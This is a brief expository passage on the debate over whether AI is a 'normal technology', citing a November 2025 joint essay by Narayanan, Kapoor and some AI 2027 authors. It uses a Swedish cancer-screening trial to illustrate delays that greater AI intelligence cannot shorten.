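The two sides disagree less about current AI than about what would happen if AI could make the changes needed to adopt it, such as redesigning a factory. In a joint essay published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would not be one if a system that capable came into use soon.

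Even then, greater intelligence would not shorten some delays. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021. Its main aim was to measure how many cancers appeared in the two years or so after each screening, so researchers had to wait that long, however fast an AI could think.
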